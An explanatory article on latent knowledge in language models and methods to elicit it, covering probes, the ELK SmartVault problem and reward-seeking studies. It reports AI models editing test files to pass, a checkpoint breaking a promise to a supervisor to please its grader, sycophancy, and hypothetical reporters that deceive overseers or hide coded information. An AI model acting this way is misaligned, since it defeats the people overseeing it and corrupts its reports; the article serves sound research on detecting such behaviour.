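# Knowledge that AI systems have but do not use, and how to elicit it

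## What does it mean for an AI system to know something and not use it?

An AI system has unused knowledge when it holds information that would improve its answer or action but affects neither, and the system is not trying to hide it. Usually, training never rewarded using the information, or nothing in the request called for it. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Latent knowledge is a broader term for all the information in a model's parameters or internal states, whether or not it shows in the output. Elicitation is any method that gets a model to reveal or apply what it already knows without giving it the answer.

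In a hypothetical case, someone gives a model a sales report and asks it only to correct the grammar. One sentence gives third-quarter sales as 4.2 million, but the table below it gives them as 2.4 million. As the model processes the page, the mismatch leaves a clear trace in its internal state, which a researcher with the right tools could read. The model moves two commas and returns the text without correcting or mentioning the contradiction.

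### Four stages at which knowledge can drop out

An error can survive such an edit for several reasons, and the remedies differ. One is that the model may have encoded a fact without recalling it. A model has encoded a fact if the fact is stored in its parameters, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind. This shows, for instance, when the model completes a text like those in its training data. It recalls the fact if it can retrieve it when a question comes in some other form. If the report had misdated a well-known merger, the model might hold the right date and still not retrieve it while correcting commas. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of something close to this. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to score each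 answer. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The researchers had to add the true answer to the list by hand, so the result is evidence of something more like recognition than recall.

In the sales report example, the model has recalled the information, or worked it out from the page, but does not express it. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a run in which several AI agents reviewed a document containing four contradictions. The model described the defect in its own words in a private channel, but the report the agents delivered flagged none of the four. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

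A model can also express the right information and then not act on it. Many models write working notes before they answer, and the notes might mention the 2.4 million while the returned text keeps the 4.2 million. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured this in cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next clinical step but the final decision did not follow it. An automatic scorer looked for the mention, so some of these models may have listed the right step among several and preferred another. A small gap does not prove good judgement, since the model with the smallest one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, committed to some action more readily, often the wrong one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports the same pattern with definitions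 the researchers had falsified. In some cases, a model identified the problem in its reasoning but accepted the definition in its verdict.

Finally, the model might leave the figure uncorrected because of who would read the correction. For example, its instructions might mention that the finance director wrote the sentence and dislikes corrections. This is concealment, which means withholding or denying information because of who would learn it or what would follow if they did, and it does not count as unused knowledge. The returned text looks the same whether the model is concealing knowledge or failing to use it, so a test for concealment has to vary the audience or the stakes and check whether the output changes.

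### How a language model works

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

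The parameters, also called weights, are the strengths of the connections in the network. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes while it processes a text, so they are different for every text.

A token $i$ with score $s_i$ gets the probability $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, so the odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores, called the logit margin. If YES scores 2 points above NO, it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. If a piece of information cuts that margin from 2 to 1, it has affected the computation, but a program that always takes the highest-scoring token will still print YES.

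Knowledge can also go unused because the next token depends only on the last layer's activations at the last token, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. What the model has worked out about the sales table can affect the output only if it reaches those activations, and it may not. Even if it does, it may change little, because the most likely next word in a corrected sentence is usually the word already in the report.

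The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts how billions or trillions of examples continue, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of data. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. In one form, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In another, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is right or code works.

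Many current models also learn to produce thinking, text that a model generates for itself before it gives its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a riddle whose solution is a coffee bean. A model without thinking answered "sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A model with thinking tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the right one. Thinking gives a model more computation and puts intermediate results where later tokens can draw on them, which can help with information that would otherwise go unused. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested agents on tasks that always required an outside tool. In the plain version of one Qwen3 model, cases of judging correctly that a tool was needed and then acting wrongly outnumbered the reverse by 42.58 percentage points. In the thinking version the difference was 1.96 points. (A difference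 near zero can also mean that errors in the two directions cancel out, so this alone does not show that the errors disappeared.)

### What "know" means here

Researchers in this field say that a model knows something when its parameters or activations carry the information and some method can read it out, or get the model to state it or act on it, without supplying the answer. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, measure knowledge by how often a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. This definition does not settle whether a model believes anything in the way a person does.

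*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones, a distinction that fits the operational sense well. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement that someone is making right now is occurrent. In a neural network, dispositional attitudes would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations, which is roughly the difference between encoding a fact and recalling it. Chalmers also suggests less loaded words, such as "models" and "goals" in place of "beliefs" and "desires". A thermostat may have no beliefs, but we can say that it plausibly represents the temperature and has a target without deciding whether it has a mind.

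Under a philosophical standard proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein, a representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model uses it to determine its output. Unused knowledge fails the last condition. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a signal that was almost unused. From the fifth layer on, a model's activations separated invented entities from real ones with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the direction in the activations that marked the difference barely steered the model's behaviour.

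The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model *tend* to use the representation. The model's representation of the mismatch in the sales report might have no effect on its output during a grammar check, but determine its answer when the user asks whether the figures agree. That difference is good evidence that the model itself can use the information, not just that a researcher's classifier can detect it. If no request or intervention makes the representation affect the output, the information still counts as "latent knowledge" by definition, but only in a weak sense.

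### Whether models have beliefs

Some researchers use the word "belief" anyway. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) accepts that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but argues for analysing them in terms of beliefs, partly because stricter definitions would also exclude many beliefs that people hold.

The best-known reservation about saying that a language model knows things comes from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagines a simple question-answering system that correctly states that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The underlying model has computed which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. A person who gives the same answer can look it up, ask someone or argue the point, while a bare model has nothing outside its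 text to check its words against. But Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and that is most of what research on latent knowledge needs.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what training aims at with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. Similarly, a network trained to predict text might represent which statements are true because doing so helps it predict. They claim only that this is a live hypothesis.

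The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that the earlier paper was a caution about the use of words and made no metaphysical claim. On this view, "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can check whether the pot is full of water and change what they say accordingly. The word fits better as systems gain vision, tools and the ability to act. Many AI agents already browse the web and run code, so the caution applies less to them than it did to the chatbots of 2022.

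Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took an empirical route and asked whether talk of beliefs predicts anything. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different requests, such as stating a probability, making a decision or taking a bet at given odds. From some of a model's responses they inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no choice $a$ they assumed

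$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta > 0,$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. With the most capable models the predictions put responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weak models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open. All 16 requests also turned on the same unknown, so the result is that a capable model's responses hang together when the matter is in front of it. Whether the inferred belief would make itself felt while the model was busy with something else, such as commas, is a different question.

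### Why unused knowledge matters

The most obvious effect of leaving knowledge unused is lower accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's ordinary answer. It could in principle have risen a further 40%, but the correct answers needed for that gain never appeared in the samples. The three models were old and had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions covered only spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, so these figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy current systems lose.

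A more worrying problem is that a system may fail to warn users about errors it can recognize. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the sales report. One question gives a classifier's accuracy as 95%, its precision as 90% and its recall as 85% on balanced data, and asks for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The three figures cannot all be true. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a recall of 85% means 85 correct detections, a precision of 90% then means about 9 false alarms, and accuracy is roughly 88%. GPT-4 put the numbers into the formula and returned 0.874, but it identified the inconsistency when the researchers asked whether the question had a problem.

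They gave four models 1,000 such flawed questions in three ways: with a plain request to answer, with a hint to state any issue that prevents a valid answer, and with a direct question about whether there was such an issue. The table gives the percentage of questions in which the model recognised the flaw.

| Model | Plain request | With a hint | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
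| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

These are older models, and the last column probably overstates how well they spot flaws. Every question in the test had a flaw, so a model that habitually answered "yes, there is an issue" would also have scored well. Still, the hint alone nearly quadrupled Qwen's rate without identifying the flaw.

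These numbers also show that a test can underestimate a system. Anyone who tried only the plain request would conclude that Qwen2.5-72B can spot about one in nine faulty questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance, mostly referring to tests that make systems look more useful than they are. Unused knowledge makes systems look less capable than they are, which matters most when a test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability. Gekhman and colleagues add that undisclosed knowledge may surface unexpectedly later, for instance as sensitive information that no one meant to share.

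### "Inaccessible information"

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing each prediction with what she then says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking. But no one can check a statement about her thoughts in the same way, and nothing in the training leads the model to put that representation into words.

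Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, given other accessible information, or if the simplest model that provides some accessible information would also provide it. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next day might also predict the next month, though Christiano is unsure how far one can rely on such transfer. All other information is inaccessible. Christiano worried that people who can direct AI only by what they can check might lose out to AI systems that plan with inaccessible information, much as a company run entirely on A/B tests of easily measured things would run down what it could not measure, such as the state of its code and its customers' goodwill. The following year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into a concrete research problem.

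The sales report falls outside Christiano's category. Anyone can compare a sentence with a table, so a developer could reward a model for flagging the mismatch. Unused knowledge includes both cases like this and cases in which no one can check the answer. The checkable cases are especially useful for research because people can use them to find out whether an elicitation method has worked.

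## Why would training leave a system's knowledge unused?

Training changes a model only by way of a score, the loss $L$, which is lower for better outputs. Each step shifts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Usually $L$ depends only on the model's output. Suppose that a grammar edit which also mentions the contradiction in a sales report scores exactly as well as one that only fixes the commas. Then both behaviours have the same loss, and no step favours mentioning the contradiction.

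If a model's training score doesn't depend on some piece of knowledge, a good score doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. For example, a model may represent whether a report's figures agree because that helped it predict text in pretraining. Later training on grammar edits can leave this representation in place without giving it any influence on the edited text. The model might still mention a mismatch, because training on some tasks often changes behaviour on others.

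### Imitation, approval and narrow rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If most pages about cracking knuckles warn of arthritis, "arthritis" is the best prediction, even for a model that has encoded the medical evidence against it. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA to test for this problem, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

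Those figures are for GPT-3 and its contemporaries. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA straight after pretraining, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. This suggests that the pretrained model held many correct answers it was not giving, although feedback can also teach a model to avoid answers that sound like folklore. The questions have been public for five years, so a high score today is weak evidence that a model is truthful.

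Human feedback has its own blind spot, because it rewards approval. A rater who holds a mistaken view may prefer an answer that agrees with it, and training then moves the model towards agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The assistants they tested often gave up correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt, which is hard to explain if they had no idea of the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, and later traced part of the problem to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. (A general habit of agreeing leaves the correct answer unused, but leaving it out because this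 particular user would dislike it is concealment.)

Rewards for a narrow set of tasks depend on even less of what a system knows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The coin was always there, so the agent learned to run to the right and could succeed without using anything it represented about the coin. The paper also describes two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on programming tasks. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the reward depended only on passing a set of automatic tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The models could presumably tell a working program from a doctored test, but the reward did not depend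 on the difference. Narrow training can also make agents worse at acting on what they notice, whereas reinforcement learning for correct answers can improve recall.

### The SmartVault

In these cases, someone who spotted the problem could write a better score. That isn't possible when people can't tell which answer is right. Christiano and colleagues analysed this situation in 2021 for the Alignment Research Center, a small research non-profit that Christiano had founded.

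"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its AI contains a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera would show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people and carries them out. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

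If the predictor gets the footage right in such a case, something in its computation must reflect the tampering, because the camera no longer shows the room. So the predictor has latent knowledge that the diamond is gone, but the video it outputs doesn't show this.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can write reliable training answers for the hardest cases, so people would train the reporter on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and they understand everything that happens. They would then hope that it still answers truthfully when a stronger AI takes over.

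To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human judge reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

Reasoning with the net means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor fixes the earlier footage and the actions, infers what is happening, and uses that to predict the later footage. The human judge sees the actions and all the footage, and infers what happened. The two nets can have very different variables. The predictor's might record what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack".

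The predictor infers a state $s$, and a person would see only part of it, $v(s)$, which consists of the actions and the footage. One possible reporter is the direct translator, which uses a function $T$ to turn the predictor's variables into the human's and answers $T(s)$. For instance, $T$ might search the points in space for the diamond and check which of the human categories that place falls under. Another possible reporter is the human simulator, which applies the human's reasoning $H$ to $v(s)$ only and answers $H(v(s))$, which is what a person would believe after watching.

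People understood what happened in every training case, so $T(s) = H(v(s))$ and the two reporters give identical answers and have identical losses. The training data therefore cannot determine which one training produces. When the visible evidence misleads people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. A search that relied on the human simulator would again favour actions that fool the camera.

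### When the labels contain mistakes

That analysis assumes that people label every training case correctly, and labeling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains a reporter on 10,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong human labels, and the reporter earns a point for each answer that matches the label. Suppose also that the predictor always contains the correct answer, so the direct translator is never wrong. The developer later tries 1,000 hard questions, and people are fooled by 300 of them.

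| Reporter | Training labels matched, of 10,000 | True answers to hard questions, of 1,000 | Human judgements matched on hard questions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Direct translator | 9,900 | 1,000 | 700 |

The direct translator loses 100 points in training because it answers correctly where the labels are wrong. On the hard questions it is more accurate than the human simulator, but the developer would not see this, because they can check answers only against human judgement, which the human simulator matches perfectly. More testing of the same kind would only add to the evidence for the human simulator, even though it is the wrong reporter.

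A developer can try to offset the lost points by adding a penalty to the loss for some feature that only a bad reporter should have. If $E$ is the number of mismatched labels, $K$ is the amount of the unwanted feature and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, training minimises $E + \lambda K$. The direct translator wins when

$$100 + \lambda K_{\text{translator}} < \lambda K_{\text{simulator}}, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda\,(K_{\text{simulator}} - K_{\text{translator}}) > 100.$$

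With perfect labels, any advantage would be enough, which is why Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as the lesser problem. They suggest several ways to reduce these errors, such as penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that have an outsized influence on the reporter. If a critic persuaded the labellers to leave all 100 mistaken questions blank, the two reporters would tie again at 9,900, and the developer would still need a penalty that reliably favours the direct translator.

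### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a penalty by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it yields a bad reporter. Suppose $K$ measures complexity. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, whereas the direct translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, so the penalty seems to favour honesty. The breaker replies that the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human. If the predictor grows and comes to represent a room as atoms or fields, translating that into "there are two people here" requires a longer and longer function. At some size $K_{\text{translator}}$ exceeds $K_{\text{simulator}}$, and the penalty then favours the human simulator.

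The Alignment Research Center then invited the public to propose ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* (2022) report 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 received smaller awards, bringing the total to $274,000. A proposal could win if it survived every counterexample the centre had listed so far, and the centre then described new counterexamples.

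Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. In his example, a thief commits a series of robberies, each time putting up a screen that shows a film of the diamond. This takes one second in the first robbery, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames, and the footage shows nothing odd. The direct translator answers "No, the diamond is gone" for both the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches to "Yes" on the tenth. A developer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as something like sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest translation would jump as well.

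Many other winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The human simulator draws only on what a person could see, so its answers should carry less information. But a reporter could encode extra information in its choice of words or, if the developer allows only short, fixed answers, in what it says about details that no observation settles. In the centre's deliberately extreme example, the reporter invents events on the dark side of the moon and uses them as a code. It would then be very informative to the other AI and still mislead people about the diamond.

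A counterexample of this kind shows that a method can fail, but the method may still work most of the time. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to rely on the tools of 2021, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject an action if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator reports only what a person would have concluded, so even one report of tampering that people can't see deserves attention.

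### Ontology identification

Much of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down the function $T$. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding $T$ ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Nothing in the AI's representation corresponds neatly to a persisting chair, but the right answer is still clearly yes if the chair has stayed there and clearly no if someone has replaced it with a copy. An honest reporter has to find what distinguishes these two histories in the AI's representation. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases, such as a chair whose parts have been replaced one by one, and ask only for answers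 that would be unambiguous to a person who knew what had happened.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents it as doubtful that real systems' concepts will differ from people's as neatly as atoms differ from chairs. Its larger concern is messy internal concepts that people would not even recognise as concepts. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, a researcher could read it off, but if the information is a complicated function of millions of activations, it becomes hard to tell whether the researcher has discovered a translation or invented one. The paper leaves open how much of the remaining difficulty this covers, saying it might be 50% or 5%.

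### The centre's work since then

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. No such solution has appeared. At the time, the group was most excited about studying why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is consistent, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the footage. The centre's later work continued in this direction, trying to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does.

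By 2025 much of this work concerned failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling its behaviour beforehand would never reveal the problem, so the team tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the network's internals, using language models with only one to four layers. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve its estimation methods for simple networks with random parameters.

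In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center sets out a more ambitious plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate quantities such as the chance of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Christiano has since returned as the centre's executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that every trained network has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. How to train a reporter that is honest whatever the predictor's internals look like remains an open question, and its best-known proponents are now pursuing a longer-term plan.

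### How often would real training go wrong?

The SmartVault argument shows that training on human answers does not guarantee honest reporting, but it includes no estimate of how often real training produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work however the model happens to reason, so a counterexample only has to be possible. They say explicitly that its likelihood does not matter for their purpose.

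There are reasons to expect either an honest reporter or a human simulator. The predictor has already computed what happened, so reading out that result may be the easiest way to answer, and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones. But a system trained on human writing already contains a good model of what people believe, which a reporter could easily reuse. Even rare labelling mistakes also favour the human simulator.

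Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether a model is reporting what it knows or simulating what a human would believe. When Ahn and colleagues asked models directly whether a question was flawed, the models usually said so, but people can spot those flaws too, so a human simulator would have passed. A decisive test needs cases in which the judges are fooled while the experimenters know the truth. Researchers have built such cases, often using probes as simple reporters.

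### Following the grader

A related test uses reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to do what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the two agree, the model's behaviour looks the same either way, just as the two reporters look the same in training. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguished the two cases by training copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred. The documents never showed how a model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

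One copy learned that the grader wanted some feature $f$ and the leadership wanted its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's output shows $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{leadership wants } f).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The conflict between the two matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might infer that users shared them, and follow them for the users' sake.

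Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's average influence grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, thus multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint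 and about 68 at the late one.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase the grader's influence on a model's behavior, but weak evidence of how often it does. It comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still considers it unclear whether scaling up current training would make models seek reward robustly. The checkpoints also weren't reporters in the SmartVault sense. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership demands honesty, reasons that the grader will run the tests, and breaks its promise. This was not a case of unused knowledge, because the model considered the information and acted against it.

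Højmark and colleagues came across unused knowledge by accident. In early trials, their models could state the planted facts when asked directly but often failed to bring them up while writing code. They changed the training to make the facts more prominent, but recall stayed low on some tasks. A small $\Delta$ can therefore mean either that the grader has little influence on a model or that the model never recalled what the grader favors.

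## How can knowledge that a system does not show be measured?

A model's answers alone can't show how much it knows but leaves out. Researchers estimate this by measuring the same knowledge from the model's outputs and from its activations, then comparing the results. Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap between the two measurements on factual questions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that most of the gap on logic problems disappeared when the comparison used the scores behind a model's answers instead of the answers themselves. Researchers can also test from behaviour alone whether a model has encoded a fact.

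### Counting correctly ranked pairs

A single answer is poor evidence of what a model knows. The model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, or start with a likely word that commits it to a worse answer overall. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score many candidate answers to each question. If $A$ is the set of correct candidates, $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones and $S(q,a)$ the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, the model's knowledge of the answer is

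$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big].$$

$K$ is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. It resembles AUC, except that it compares answers only within one question. An AUC computed over a whole dataset can be high because a score separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't raise $K$.

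Knowledge in this sense depends on the score used. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can use any of its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain. "Hidden" does not imply that the model is trying to hide anything.

The researchers tried three external scores: the probability that the model would generate the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model chooses "correct" when shown the answer and asked whether it is right. Their internal score was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each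 correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. If the questions had also covered facts the model did not know, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, rather than which answer was right.

One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave the candidates these scores:

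| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

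Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and only the probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair. However, it scores all six answers below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would label them all wrong. $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so the cut-off doesn't affect it.

### The size of the gap

The full comparison covered the open models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Another language model graded the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so Gekhman and colleagues added it. The probe beat all three external scores on every question type with every model. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. The 40% average does not mean that the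 models left 40% of their knowledge out of their answers.

P(True) was the best external score throughout. It did especially well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap was small. The models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to generate.

Under a stricter count, the share of questions where the probe ranked a true answer first but the model never produced it falls from 9% to 7.2%. In these cases, none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe still ranked every pair correctly. Luck could explain some of these cases, since a random order puts one correct answer above five wrong ones a sixth of the time. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the questions about spouses, where the published counts imply an average of more than 200 distinct candidates. The models also had to answer without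 thinking first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that thinking brings out correct answers that models almost never produce otherwise, so a model may still be able to produce an answer that is missing from 1,000 samples taken without thinking.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half the conclusions followed. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about software tests. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

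This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge, but the researchers also checked the logit margin between YES and NO:

$$m = u^\top h,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in the last layer at the last token, and $u$ is the difference between the weights that turn those activations into a score for YES and a score for NO. The model answers YES if $m$ is above zero. The margin had an AUC of 0.887 with no probe and no extra training. Most of the verdict had therefore reached the model's output scores, and it disappeared only in the comparison with zero.

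For example, suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6, 5 and 4, and three invalid ones have margins of 3, 2 and 1. Every valid conclusion scores higher than every invalid one, so the AUC is 1. But all six margins are above zero, so the model answers YES to all six and is right about three. With a threshold of 3.5 instead of zero, it would get all six right.

In this example the average margin is about 2 standard deviations above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6, so the model answered YES to even the least convincing conclusion. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same result without any labelled answers by placing the threshold at the median margin, though this relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

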